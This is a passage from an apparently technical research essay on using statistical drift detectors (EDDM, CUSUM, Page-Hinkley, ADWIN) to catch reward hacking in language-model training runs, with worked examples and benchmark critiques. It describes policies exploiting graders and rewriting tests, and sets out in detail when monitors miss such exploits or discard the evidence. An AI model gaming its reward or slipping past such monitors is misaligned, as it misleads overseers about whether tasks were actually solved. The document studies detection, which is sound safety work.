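EDDM issues a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and declares drift below 0.90. The ratio falls when errors come closer together, so EDDM, like DDM, raises an alarm only when performance gets worse. An exploit that cut failures from 20% to 5% would increase the average distance between failures from 5 rollouts towards 20, which would raise the stored maximum and make an alarm more likely after the exploit is repaired.

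Khan and Sadaoui note that EDDM is sensitive to noise and so prone to false alarms. Its fixed thresholds are part of the reason. At a 20% failure rate, after 80 errors, chance typically moves the average distance between errors by about 10%, and a drop of about that size counts as drift. Menelaus, a Python library of drift detectors, starts testing after only 30 errors. In a training run, the distances also depend on how the log orders the rollouts within a step. That order can be arbitrary, so shuffling the log could change whether EDDM raises an alarm.

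### Cumulative sum tests

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up how far each observation xₜ is from a target value T. The upward and downward forms are

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + xₜ − T − K)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ + T − K − xₜ)

Each sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when one of them passes a threshold. The slack K makes the test ignore small differences. Because the differences add up, a modest change that lasts can set off an alarm even if no single observation looks unusual.

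The target is often unknown, so the Page-Hinkley test uses the running mean x̄ₜ instead. Its upward form is

mₜ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ)

with an alarm when mₜ − min(m₁, …, mₜ) > λ

Here δ is the slack and λ is the threshold. The downward form adds δ instead of subtracting it, and raises an alarm when mₜ falls more than λ below its highest value so far.

In the invented run's log, ten entries of 1.1 precede a jump to 1.7. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the upward Page-Hinkley statistic stays at zero for the first ten entries, then rises to 0.45, 0.85 and 1.21, so it exceeds λ and raises the alarm at the third entry of 1.7. It rises by less each time because the running mean is moving toward 1.7.

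Both δ and λ are in units of reward, so a library's default settings may not suit a particular run. The Page-Hinkley test in Menelaus defaults to a slack δ of 0.01 and a threshold λ of 20. On the same log, these settings would never raise an alarm, because the statistic would peak at about 18.4 before the running mean caught up with the reward.

Feeding the test individual rollouts creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. CapyMOA, another Python library for data streams, defaults to δ = 0.005 and λ = 50. Rewards in the invented run have a standard deviation of 1.2 before the jump. With these values, treating the sum as a random walk gives an average of roughly 2,000 rollouts between false alarms, or about one false alarm every four steps at 512 rollouts per step.

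Changing the reward scale would also change the test's sensitivity. If the developers doubled every reward, a jump of the same relative size would raise the statistic twice as fast, although GRPO's updates would hardly change. Dividing the rewards by a standard deviation measured before the run doesn't help if a later reward version changes the scale.

### Which direction should raise an alarm?

DDM's one-sided rule is reasonable for classifiers, and other detectors use one too. Ross and colleagues define their detection problem as finding an increase in the error rate. They argue that drift that leaves the error rate unchanged is very rare and doesn't matter much, since the classifier still works. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) tracks the size of prediction errors and ignores decreases because they are "typically benign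 and not actionable".

These arguments assume that a fall in recorded error means better predictions. In a training run, a fall in recorded failures might instead mean the policy has found a flaw in the grader. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists sudden reward spikes and impossible scores among the signs of reward tampering. A detector that tests only for worsening performance would miss such a spike.

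An upward CUSUM or Page-Hinkley test on the reward would respond to an exploit that raises the average reward, but not to attempts that earn nothing, like the early ones by Wu and Tang's models. It can also miss an exploit that only replaces correct solutions, because the average stays the same.

Ordinary learning also raises the reward. Suppose the policy improves without exploiting the reward, and the average climbs from 1.1 by 0.03 per log entry. With the same settings as before, Page-Hinkley raises an alarm at the nineteenth entry, when the average is 1.64. The running mean includes all the earlier, lower scores, so it falls further behind as the steady climb continues. Doubling the slack to 0.2 delays this alarm to the twenty-sixth entry, but delays the alarm for the sudden jump by only one entry. A larger slack therefore makes the test more selective for sudden changes, whatever their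 cause.

A test that detects only drops in reward doesn't raise alarms when learning increases the reward, but it does respond to many planned changes. It can also respond to an exploit if the scoring adapts, as Su and Cardie's length penalty does.

The table compares the tests when each change is large and lasts long enough to detect. The comparison follows from how the tests work, and other changes in the same run could alter the outcome.

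| Event | DDM on failures | Upward test on reward | Downward test on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit raises the pass rate | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| The policy learns the task | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| The curriculum moves to harder tasks | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| The developers raise the bonus for passing | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| A bonus for style fades out | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
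| The developers repair an exploited grader | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| An exploit triggers a growing length penalty | No alarm | Perhaps a brief alarm | Alarm |

Running both forms tests for changes in both directions. CUSUM in Menelaus does this by default, while Page-Hinkley defaults to upward changes only. Running two tests gives more chances for a false alarm, so developers would need stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. A two-sided test would also respond to almost every planned change in the table.

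Developers could also monitor something that should stay rare during honest learning, such as attempts to tamper with the tests. In the Alignment Forum experiment, the rate of such attempts before training was 0.09%. If DDM counted each attempt as an error, 10,000 rollouts at that rate would give a drift line of about 0.18%. A rise to 5% would then set off an alarm after about 110 more rollouts, including roughly five attempts, whether or not the attempts earned any reward. This works only for exploits that the developers already know how to recognise.

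## ADWIN and the cost of forgetting old data

DDM reacts more slowly as its baseline gets longer, and a cumulative sum test needs a target that someone has to choose or estimate. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids both problems by keeping old observations only while they are consistent with recent ones. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced it so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data might change. Unlike DDM, it responds to rises as well as falls, so it can raise an alarm when an exploit pushes the pass rate up. But it deletes the older data after an alarm, which is a problem for a monitor.

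### How ADWIN tests its window

ADWIN reads numbers between 0 and 1 and adds each one to a window. After each addition, it checks every split of the window into an older part with n₀ observations and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least a threshold, ε_cut, at any split, ADWIN drops the oldest observations and tests again until no split shows a difference that large. The window keeps growing as long as nothing changes.

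The threshold depends on the sizes of both parts through

m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

m depends mostly on the size of the smaller part. With 1,000 old observations and 10 new ones, m is about 9.9, and adding a million more old ones would only raise it to just under 10.

The user chooses δ, which sets the tolerance for false alarms. For a window of n observations, the rigorous threshold is

ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

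It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded, independent observations is likely to be from its expected value. The n inside the logarithm allows for the number of splits that ADWIN tests. Since the inequality covers every distribution on [0, 1], the threshold has to allow for the largest possible variance, 1/4. Bifet and Gavaldà considered this too conservative and used a more practical threshold in their implementations:

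ε_cut = √( (2/m) · σ² · L ) + 2L/(3m), where L = ln(2 ln(n)/δ)

Here σ² is the variance observed in the window. The square-root term comes from approximating the difference between the averages as normally distributed, and the added term protects against false alarms when one part is too small for that approximation to be accurate.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and a policy passes 40% of its first 1,000 rollouts, then 55% of the rollouts after that. The table shows the test for the split at the true point of change.

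| New rollouts | m | Difference in pass rate | Rigorous threshold | Practical threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 167 | 0.15 | 0.198 | 0.175 | Neither |
| 400 | 286 | 0.15 | 0.152 | 0.129 | Practical only |

Going by expected counts, the practical test triggers after about 280 new rollouts and the rigorous one after about 418. Pass rates near one half have almost the maximum variance, so using the observed variance makes little difference here. The practical threshold is lower mainly because it corrects less for testing many splits.

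### What the theorem guarantees

Bifet and Gavaldà's Theorem 3.1 has two parts:

- **False alarms:** if the true mean has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
- **Missed changes:** if the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut at some split, then with probability at least 1 − δ, ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or to something shorter.

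The limit on false alarms applies to each observation, so with δ = 0.01 and 512 rollouts per training step, it would permit about five false alarms per step. The actual rate should be much lower because the rigorous threshold is conservative, but the theorem doesn't establish how much lower.

The guarantee against missed changes covers only changes larger than twice the threshold, so ADWIN can raise an alarm at a change that the guarantee doesn't cover. In the example, the guarantee doesn't cover the rise from 40% to 55%, however long the new pass rate lasts, because 2ε_cut stays above 0.15 with only 1,000 old rollouts.

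The proof also has a gap. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that it treats the length of the window as fixed, when the length depends on the data. They instead prove a bound that holds at once for every window that could occur in a stream of T observations. There are at most T² of these, and covering them all requires a much smaller δ, which they set to 1/T³. Their version of the threshold is

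ε_cut = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n₀) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n₁) )

For the 1,400 rollouts in the example, this threshold is about 0.27, even if the stream ends there. A monitor that used it would raise more trustworthy alarms, but would miss the change of 0.15.

### How ADWIN saves memory

Storing every observation and testing every split would be slow on a long stream. Bifet and Gavaldà's efficient version, ADWIN2, groups observations into buckets and stores only a summary of each bucket, such as its count and total. New observations start in buckets of size one. When the number of buckets of one size exceeds a set limit, ADWIN2 merges the two oldest into a bucket twice as large. Older data therefore ends up in larger buckets.

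With at most five buckets of each size, about 90 buckets can summarise a million observations. ADWIN2 only tests splits that fall between buckets, so the number of tests, like the number of buckets, grows with the logarithm of the window's length. It therefore needs little enough computation to run on every rollout.

The summaries are less useful for investigating an alarm. A bucket holding the total of 4,096 rewards doesn't record which tasks they came from or which rollouts rewrote the tests, so a developer who later wants to separate easy tasks from hard ones needs the original log.

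### Sudden and slow changes

In one of Bifet and Gavaldà's illustrations, the mean of a stream drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and ADWIN cuts the window after 10 steps. In another, the mean changes gradually and ADWIN first cuts the window after about 200 steps. These delays depend on the settings and the stream's noise. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 earlier pass-or-fail rollouts, ADWIN would need about 37 new rollouts to detect the same drop using the practical threshold.

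When the mean changes gradually, the newer part of ADWIN's window includes observations from when the change had barely begun, whereas after a sudden jump every new observation comes from the new process. If the mean rises by α per observation, the average over the first n₁ observations on the slope is αn₁/2 above the old mean. When the stable period before the change is long, the detection delay is roughly proportional to 1/d² for a jump of size d and to α^(−2/3) for a slope. A slope eight times gentler therefore takes about four times as long to detect.

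Experiments on classifiers suggest that this is a problem in practice. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations of retraining policies, including one that retrained the model after each ADWIN alarm. On artificial streams of 10,000 observations, the rule linking inputs to labels changed either at once or over 1,000 steps. Dasari describes ADWIN as blind to the gradual change. When the model did not learn between retrainings, retraining on a fixed schedule did significantly better than waiting for ADWIN, for both sudden and gradual changes.

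The settings may explain part of this result. Dasari used a window size of 500 and δ = 0.002. If 500 was the maximum window size, the rigorous threshold would never fall below about 0.235, so only a very large change in the error rate would set off an alarm. Lowering δ to 0.001 made ADWIN sometimes miss even the sudden change.

### Do rollouts meet ADWIN's assumptions?

ADWIN assumes observations have known bounds. Pass-or-fail results have them, but other rewards may need rescaling. In the invented run, rewards range from 0.5 to 3.5, a span of 3. Without rescaling, the rigorous threshold would be a third of what it should be, and ADWIN would raise too many alarms. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 3 would fix this until the developers raised the bonus for passing from 3 to 6.

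A very wide range causes the opposite problem. In Su and Cardie's length-penalty experiment, the average reward started at about −4.4, and individual rewards could be much lower. If a monitor mapped the range from −10 to 1 onto [0, 1], a 20-point rise in accuracy would appear as a rise of only 0.018. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), on forecasting cloud computing demand, reports a related failure in which ADWIN raised no alarm in any of four drift scenarios, even with δ at a permissive 0.05. The paper points to ADWIN's assumption that values range from 0 to 1, because the forecasting errors were typically only about 0.17.

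Rewards from successive rollouts aren't independent, because each policy update depends on earlier rollouts. Komiyama and colleagues use a form of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for this. It lets each observation's expected value depend on everything that came before, and it limits how far the observed average strays from the average of those expected values. Updating the policy at every step therefore doesn't invalidate the rigorous bound. But the updates keep changing the expected reward, and the false-alarm guarantee requires a constant mean, so the guarantee rarely applies while the policy is learning. Even an alarm that correctly detects a change in the mean doesn't show whether the policy is exploiting the reward.

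As with DDM, grouped rollouts can cause extra false alarms because rollouts of the same task tend to pass or fail together. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) advises against applying its detector to raw data when successive observations are strongly correlated.

Giving ADWIN one average per training step would avoid the correlation within groups but make the alarm much slower. Suppose the pass rate averages 40% for 100 steps of 512 rollouts each, then rises to 55%. With δ = 0.01, the practical test needs about 80 more steps to raise an alarm. Even a rise to 95% takes about 15 steps. Averaging reduces the first term of the threshold by making the data less noisy, but it doesn't reduce the second, which depends only on the number of observations. An exploit as early as the one Wu and Tang's models found would also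 appear long before ADWIN had 100 steps to compare it with.

In *SoftModel* (2026), ADWIN monitored a neural model's errors during continual learning. It detected the shift in all 32 runs that had one, but it also raised an alarm in 6 of 16 runs without a shift. False alarms can be a bigger problem when the monitored event is rare. On a set of card transactions of which 3.5% were fraudulent, Dasari found that false alarms used up the entire retraining budget before the drift in 51 of 54 configurations. ADWIN may have the same problem with other rare signals, such as attempts to tamper with tests, although the fraud result comes from a single dataset.

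ADWIN also compares only averages. In *OPTWIN*, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) give an example in which a model's errors change from values between 0.3 and 0.7 to a mixture of zeros and ones. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so ADWIN doesn't detect the change. Their detector, OPTWIN, also tests for changes in variance. In a training run, that could reveal a switch from partial credit to pass-or-fail scoring that left the average unchanged.

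### What happens after an alarm

Suppose the policy fails 20% of its first 400 rollouts, then finds an exploit that cuts the failure rate to 5%. ADWIN's practical test with δ = 0.01 raises an alarm after about 208 more rollouts.

ADWIN responds just as readily to a planned change. When the curriculum in the invented run cuts the share of easy problems from 80% to 20%, the pass rate falls from 50% to 20%, and ADWIN raises an alarm after about 74 new rollouts if its window already holds 1,000. It raises the same kind of alarm in both cases, and the averages of the older and newer rollouts show the direction of the change but not its cause.

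After ADWIN raises an alarm for the exploit, it starts dropping the oldest rollouts. It may not drop all the honest ones at once, because it stops when the remaining difference is no longer significant. As more exploited rollouts arrive, smaller differences become significant, so it drops more of the old data. After 5,000 rollouts at the new rate, only about 90 of the original 400 would remain, less than 2% of the window. The window's average pass rate would be close to 95%, and further exploitation at the same rate would cause no alarm.

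That leaves one chance to catch the exploit. If it starts during a planned change, the developers may attribute the alarm to the change and not investigate. Suppose a new task mix should raise the pass rate from 20% to 40%, but an exploit that begins at the same time raises it to 60%. ADWIN correctly detects a rise, but it doesn't compare the new rate with the expected 40%. By the time anyone becomes suspicious, it may have deleted most of the rollouts from before the change.

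An exploit that spreads slowly is also harder to recognise, because ADWIN's window keeps only recent data. If the pass rate climbs from 20% to 90% at one percentage point per step, with 512 rollouts per step, the window settles at about 5,600 rollouts, or 11 steps, once ADWIN starts cutting. The average in the window is then only about 5.5 points below the current pass rate. ADWIN would keep raising alarms throughout the climb, but each would report a small difference between two recent periods, not the full 70-point rise. Honest learning at the same speed would produce the same series of alarms.

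### Why learners benefit from forgetting

Deleting old data makes sense for a system that has to act on current conditions. One example is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and gets a reward only from the one it picks. If an arm's average reward changes, old results mislead the algorithm about which arm to choose. In *Scaling Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms*, Fouché, Komiyama and Böhm (2019) combined ADWIN with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, and applied the combination to predictive maintenance.

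Komiyama and colleagues developed the idea further and analysed it mathematically. Their algorithm runs a detector on each arm and discards all data from every arm when any detector raises an alarm. Plain ADWIN would keep the newer part of the window, but that part can include some rewards from before the change, which made the analysis difficult. In their experiments, keeping or discarding the newer part made little difference to performance.

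They tested the algorithm on 100 arms with average rewards evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1.00. A third of the way through, every average μ became 1 − μ, so the best arms became the worst, and two thirds of the way through the averages changed back. Over 100 runs, the version with Thompson sampling lost less reward than any other method they compared. It also did best when the averages changed gradually and when they didn't change at all.

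In another test, only the ten best arms changed. Their average rewards fell to 0.5 for the middle third of the run and then recovered. The algorithm still did better than its competitors, but it sometimes missed these changes and kept losing reward. One reason is that a bandit algorithm gets no data from arms it has stopped choosing, so it can easily miss their recovery. Similarly, if a policy in training has stopped trying an exploit, developers can't tell from its rewards whether they have repaired the grader or accidentally made the exploit profitable again.

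Komiyama and colleagues measure ADWIN's error as the gap between the window's average and the current true mean, added up over the stream. They prove that with M sudden changes in T observations, this total grows no faster than √(MT), ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the size of the changes. This is a good result for a learner, which needs an accurate estimate of each option's current average reward. But this error is the wrong measure for a monitor. If an exploit holds the pass rate at 95%, an estimate of 95% has no error by this standard, even though the policy may be solving almost none of the tasks.

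Later work on bandits also uses resets to handle rewards that depend on one another. In *Adaptive Requesting in Decentralized Edge Networks via Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhuang, Yang and Chen (2026) studied devices that choose where to request data in a shared network, where each device's reward depends on earlier requests and on what the others do. Their algorithm discards all its statistics after an ADWIN alarm, which they argue reduces the influence of those dependencies on later estimates. The reset helps the device relearn but does not correct the threshold that triggered it.

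Restarting after a detected change isn't always best, even for a learner. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) compares a restarting algorithm, which uses a different detector from ADWIN, with one that gives recent rewards more weight. The restarting algorithm did better when rewards drifted only slightly from round to round, because the environment then looked almost stationary. With larger drift, the weighted algorithm did better in some tests. Dasari found that when a simple classifier updated after every observation, none of the retraining strategies gave a practically significant improvement over never retraining. A policy in training also updates continually, so it may have little need for ADWIN's resets.

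Old data can also become useful again. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that keeping only recent experience improved results after large permanent changes in an agent's environment, but older experience helped when earlier conditions returned. Earlier conditions can return in training runs too, as when Shao and colleagues turned off their citation reward after step 650 and restored it at step 3,350. A monitor that still had the rollouts from before step 650 could compare the new citation scores with earlier ones under the same reward, but ADWIN might already have dropped the earlier scores from its window.

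Developers can still use ADWIN to decide when to look at a run, as long as they store the rollouts elsewhere. The stored record needs the reward version and task type for each rollout, and should include a sample from before any known exploit as a fixed baseline. ADWIN can then delete data from its window without destroying the evidence needed to explain its alarms.

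## What drift benchmarks measure and leave out

Researchers test drift detectors in two main ways. They run a detector on a stream with a known change and check when it raises an alarm, or they retrain a classifier after every alarm and measure its accuracy. Neither test can show whether a detector would find exploitation in a run with planned changes, because the benchmarks don't record whether anyone intended a change.

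### Streams with a known change

Most streams with a known change are synthetic. SEA, a common generator, draws three numbers between 0 and 10 for each example and sets the label by whether the first two add up to at most a threshold θ. An experimenter who moves θ from 9 to 8 changes the labelling rule at a chosen moment. Bifet, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *New Ensemble Methods For Evolving Data Streams*, gave a general recipe for joining an old stream to a new one. The example at time t comes from the new stream with probability

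P(new) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − t₀)/W))

where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and W is its width. With W = 1,000, the share of new examples rises from 12% to 88% over the 1,000 examples around t₀. A very small W gives an abrupt change.

When researchers know the change point, they can count misses and false alarms and measure the detection delay, but they have to decide how late an alarm can come and still count as correct. A gradual change might also justify several alarms, so Gama and colleagues recommend counting false alarms only on streams without drift. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes two measures that need no cut-off: the average distance from each alarm to the nearest change, and from each change to the nearest alarm. Researchers need both because a detector that raises alarms constantly does badly on the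 first but almost perfectly on the second.

Real streams rarely have known change points. Bifet, Holmes and colleagues used three popular real datasets and noted that nobody knew whether or when drift occurred in them. On such streams, researchers mostly measure test-then-train accuracy, where a classifier predicts each label before learning from it. This requires the correct labels but no record of the drift.

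### Eleven detectors compared

Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, ran eleven detectors on 2,760 synthetic streams of 100,000 examples each. All but 24 streams contained one change, either sudden or spread over up to 10,000 examples. The detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps learning but has no built-in way to handle drift. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 5,000 examples after the change.

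In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of changes detected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Delay is measured only for correct detections. The last column gives the average number of alarms on the 24 streams without drift.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Delay | False alarms without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 7.40% | 34.50% | 12.19% | 2,192 | 3.79 |
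| Page-Hinkley | 5.18% | 72.19% | 9.66% | 1,867 | 12.46 |
| FHDDM | 4.68% | 62.43% | 8.7% | 1,771 | 284 |
| KSWIN | 3.32% | 42.54% | 6.16% | 1,866 | 10.25 |
| HDDM | 1.65% | 76.61% | 3.23% | 1,271 | 41.83 |
| FHDDMS | 1.50% | 74.31% | 2.9% | 1,087 | 1,058 |
| DDM | 1.82% | 5.45% | 2.73% | 2,168 | 2.71 |
| RDDM | 0.89% | 25.99% | 1.72% | 2,027 | 27.96 |
| ECDD | 0.03% | 36.48% | 0.06% | 235 | 905 |
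| STEPD | 0.01% | 95.80% | 0.03% | 516 | 4,628 |
| EDDM | 0.00% | 95.18% | 0.00% | 15 | 62,914 |

HDDM, FHDDM and FHDDMS set their thresholds with Hoeffding's inequality. KSWIN compares the whole distribution of errors in two windows, while STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy. ECDD is the moving-average detector by Ross and colleagues.

EDDM raised an alarm at more than half of all examples on streams where nothing changed, so its recall of 95% and delay of 15 examples are weak evidence that it detects change well. Even the best F1 score is low. A detector that ignored the data and raised seven alarms at random points in each stream would have an F1 of about 7.5%, which is better than eight of the eleven detectors. DDM's precision and recall imply that it raised about three alarms per stream. It caught 5.45% of the changes, while three random alarms would have caught about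 14%.

Some of the false alarms may reflect real changes in the error rate. The Hoeffding tree was still learning on the streams without drift, so its errors could become rarer, and ADWIN responds to falls as well as rises. Error can also fall during drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) gives an example in which this happens because the learner is catching up, even though the labelling rule changes constantly. A detector that tracks errors therefore measures the learner as well as the data, just as a monitor that tracks rewards measures the policy as well as the scoring.

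Aguiar and Cano also varied how much of the stream changed. ADWIN detected 39% of changes that affected one whole class, but only 22% of those that affected part of one class, and its average detection delay rose from 1,909 to 2,728 examples. An exploit that works on only one type of task would also affect a small part of the training record, so a detector that tracks one overall average could easily miss it.

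Newer benchmarks address some weaknesses of this design. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Pfahringer, 2026) injects changes into seven real datasets, for example by swapping labels or shuffling input variables. This keeps the complexity of real data while giving each change a known date. The paper compares 14 detectors on abrupt and gradual changes. It also recommends choosing each detector's settings on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, so that no detector is tuned on its own test data.

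Detectors have different false-alarm rates at their default settings, so *What Changed?* (2026) adjusts each one on streams without drift until it raises no false alarms, then tests it on separate streams. With this method, EDDM could not get a high recall by raising alarms all the time. The newest paper, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (November 2026), proposes another framework for evaluating detectors.

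### How false alarms can raise accuracy

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on a dataset of electricity prices from New South Wales that became a standard benchmark for drift adaptation. The data cover 45,312 half-hour periods, and the task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. By 2013, researchers had used the data in more than 40 experiments.

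*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that a rule that always predicts the previous label is right 85.3% of the time. The price is down in 58% of periods, so if successive labels were independent, the rule would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It does much better because the label often stays the same for many periods in a row.

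Žliobaitė then considered a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm, where alarms occur at random. Without alarms, it always predicts "down" and scores 58%. With an alarm after every observation, it repeats the last label and scores 85%. In between, accuracy rises with the number of alarms, even though the alarms are unrelated to drift.

Only two of the published methods Žliobaitė tested beat the rule, with accuracies of 88.6% and 86.7%. A classifier that restarted after EDDM's alarms scored 84.9%, and one that used DDM scored 82.7%. But DDM ranked above EDDM on F1 in Aguiar and Cano's comparison, where EDDM raised far more false alarms. The original DDM paper reported 10.4% error, or 89.6% accuracy, but on only part of the data, so its result isn't directly comparable with the rule's score.

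Albert Bifet extended the criticism in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). When successive observations depend on each other, a method that doesn't detect change can improve accuracy by triggering retraining. According to Komorniczak's summary, rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals did better than every drift detector in Bifet's study.

Komorniczak's experiments used a detector that raised alarms at random on synthetic streams and rebuilt the classifier after each one. Higher accuracy was correlated mainly with fewer missed changes but also, more weakly, with more false alarms. With some generators, accuracy was almost unrelated to detection quality because the changes barely affected the classifier. Accuracy also doesn't measure the time spent on unnecessary retraining. When Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald used their detector, OPTWIN, to decide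 when to retrain an image classifier, the process ran 21% faster than with ADWIN because OPTWIN raised fewer false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that drift detectors add something beyond frequent retraining. In *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) fed a neural network's uncertainty about its predictions to the detector ADWIN and retrained the network after each alarm. For comparison, they retrained it the same number of times at evenly spaced or random points. ADWIN's timing was significantly better on three of seven real data streams, including the electricity data. Even spacing was better on two, and the choice made little difference on the other two.

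Giving every method the same number of retrainings makes the test fairer. However, Winter and colleagues set ADWIN's δ separately for each stream, from 0.1 down to 10⁻²⁰. A developer starting a new kind of training run would have no comparable data for choosing δ. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives a more sceptical assessment of drift detection in general. In its experiments, the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it had any mechanism for handling drift.

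An unnecessary alarm can still improve a classifier by triggering retraining on recent data. A developer who investigates such an alarm gets no similar benefit, so even a large gain in test-then-train accuracy would be poor evidence that a detector is useful for finding exploitation.

### Valid change and poisoned data

Work on adversarial concept drift comes closer to the problem, because it separates changes a learner should follow from changes it should resist. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, consider an attacker who adds false examples to a data stream. During a stable period, these examples can make the learner adapt to a change that never happened. They can also contradict a valid change while it is happening, which can slow or stop the learner's adaptation.

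Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that insert individual corrupted examples, such as ones with flipped labels, from attacks that insert a whole coherent pattern. Individual examples may look like outliers, and they mainly interfere with adaptation to a valid change. A coherent pattern is harder to filter out and can set off a false alarm by itself. They argue that existing detectors can't separate either kind of attack from valid drift, because the detectors measure how far two distributions differ without examining what the new data contain.

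Their own detector trains a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, to reconstruct recent examples and their labels. It averages the reconstruction error over each batch and follows the trend across batches. The error rises when new examples no longer fit what the network has learned. They modify the training so that poisoned examples influence the network less, and they report that the detector withstands poisoning well, whether the stream is fully labeled or has only a few labels.

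This attacker is an outsider who knows the data and wants to damage the learner, but a policy in training can learn an exploit without any such aim. The attacker's examples are also false, whereas an exploiting rollout accurately records what the policy did and the score it received. Filtering out corrupted records would therefore leave the exploitation in place.

The amount of bad data differs too. Korycki and Krawczyk expect poisoned examples to be a small and perhaps periodic part of the stream, while valid drift becomes increasingly common. Exploitation can also become increasingly common, as it did in Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini. A detector that kept learning from recent rollouts might learn to reconstruct exploiting ones very well and treat them as normal. This follows from the design of the method, which Korycki and Krawczyk tested on classification streams.

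### Intended change as a label

The electricity data contain one clearly deliberate change. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) dates it to 2 May, when new arrangements allowed wholesale electricity sales between New South Wales and neighbouring markets. Three variables that had been constant began to fluctuate. Few changes in real datasets are dated, so this one is useful for testing detectors. But an alarm at that date counts as a success even though the people running the market already knew about the change. *AIBL* (2026), which still uses the data, doesn't measure recovery from particular changes because the dataset doesn't mark any.

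None of these benchmarks labels changes as intended or unintended. *What Changed?* labels its synthetic streams as real drift, virtual drift or no drift, and checks whether a detector identifies the type correctly. It also uses readings from optical sensors that track flying insects, in which a controlled temperature schedule produced five documented changes. The experimenters planned those changes, but the benchmark still treats them as drift to detect. Korycki and Krawczyk's distinction between valid and poisoned change is closer to the distinction between intended and unintended change, but most of what they call valid drift is unplanned.

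The nearest equivalent for language models is DriftBench, from *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026). It tests whether a monitor can detect when a language-model agent's stored skills have gone out of date, for instance because a web address or software interface has changed. The benchmark includes "hard negatives", which change text or values without breaking anything the skill depends on, so a monitor that raises an alarm at every difference will do badly on them. The labels still depend on whether a change breaks the skill, so DriftBench would rightly count an alarm as correct if a software company deliberately changed an interface and the skill stopped working.

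Most drift benchmarks count detecting a change in the labelling rule towards recall. If developers made an equivalent change to the reward on purpose, the same detection would be a false alarm. A detector with better recall on these benchmarks could therefore raise more false alarms at planned changes.

### A two-by-two test

A suitable test would independently vary whether the run has a planned change and whether the policy exploits the reward. Korycki and Krawczyk's scenarios have a similar structure, with attacks during stable periods and during valid drift. For a training run, the four combinations would measure the following.

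| | No exploitation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| **No planned change** | False alarms caused by noise and honest learning | Detection rate and delay in an otherwise steady run |
| **Planned change** | Additional false alarms caused by the planned change | Whether the monitor can still detect exploitation when something else is changing |

Testing a detector only on runs without a planned reward change would hide the main difficulty, which is telling exploitation apart from a planned change. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 5% of runs with neither exploitation nor a planned change, 90% with exploitation alone, 90% with a planned change alone, and 95% with both. It detects at least 90% of exploitation whether or not a change is planned. But if one run in ten involves exploitation, the probability of exploitation after an alarm is 67% in runs without a planned change and only 10.5%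 in runs with one, barely above the 10% base rate.

Testing only the right-hand column would also be misleading, because a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. The effects of the planned change and exploitation can also cancel out, as they did when the invented run dropped its easy problems and exploitation kept the average reward unchanged. A detector that uses only the average might therefore raise an alarm when the planned change happens alone but not when exploitation accompanies it.

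Researchers could build the experiment on a coding environment like Wu and Tang's. Every run would start from the same checkpoint. The policy would have write access to the tests in half the runs, and half of each group would include a planned change to the reward. The original tests, kept out of the policy's reach, would provide the reference reward and show when exploitation begins. Researchers would need them in all four conditions, because a policy without write access might find a different exploit.

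Experimenters can control whether an exploit is available, but not whether the policy learns it. If a policy never uses the exploit, the monitor hasn't missed anything, so the results should list that run separately. The planned change might also affect when exploitation starts. Trying several dates for the change, some well before the expected onset and others near or after it, would show how the monitor handles different amounts of overlap between the change and the exploitation. The test should also include changes to both the task mix and the reward version, since a monitor might handle one well and the other badly.

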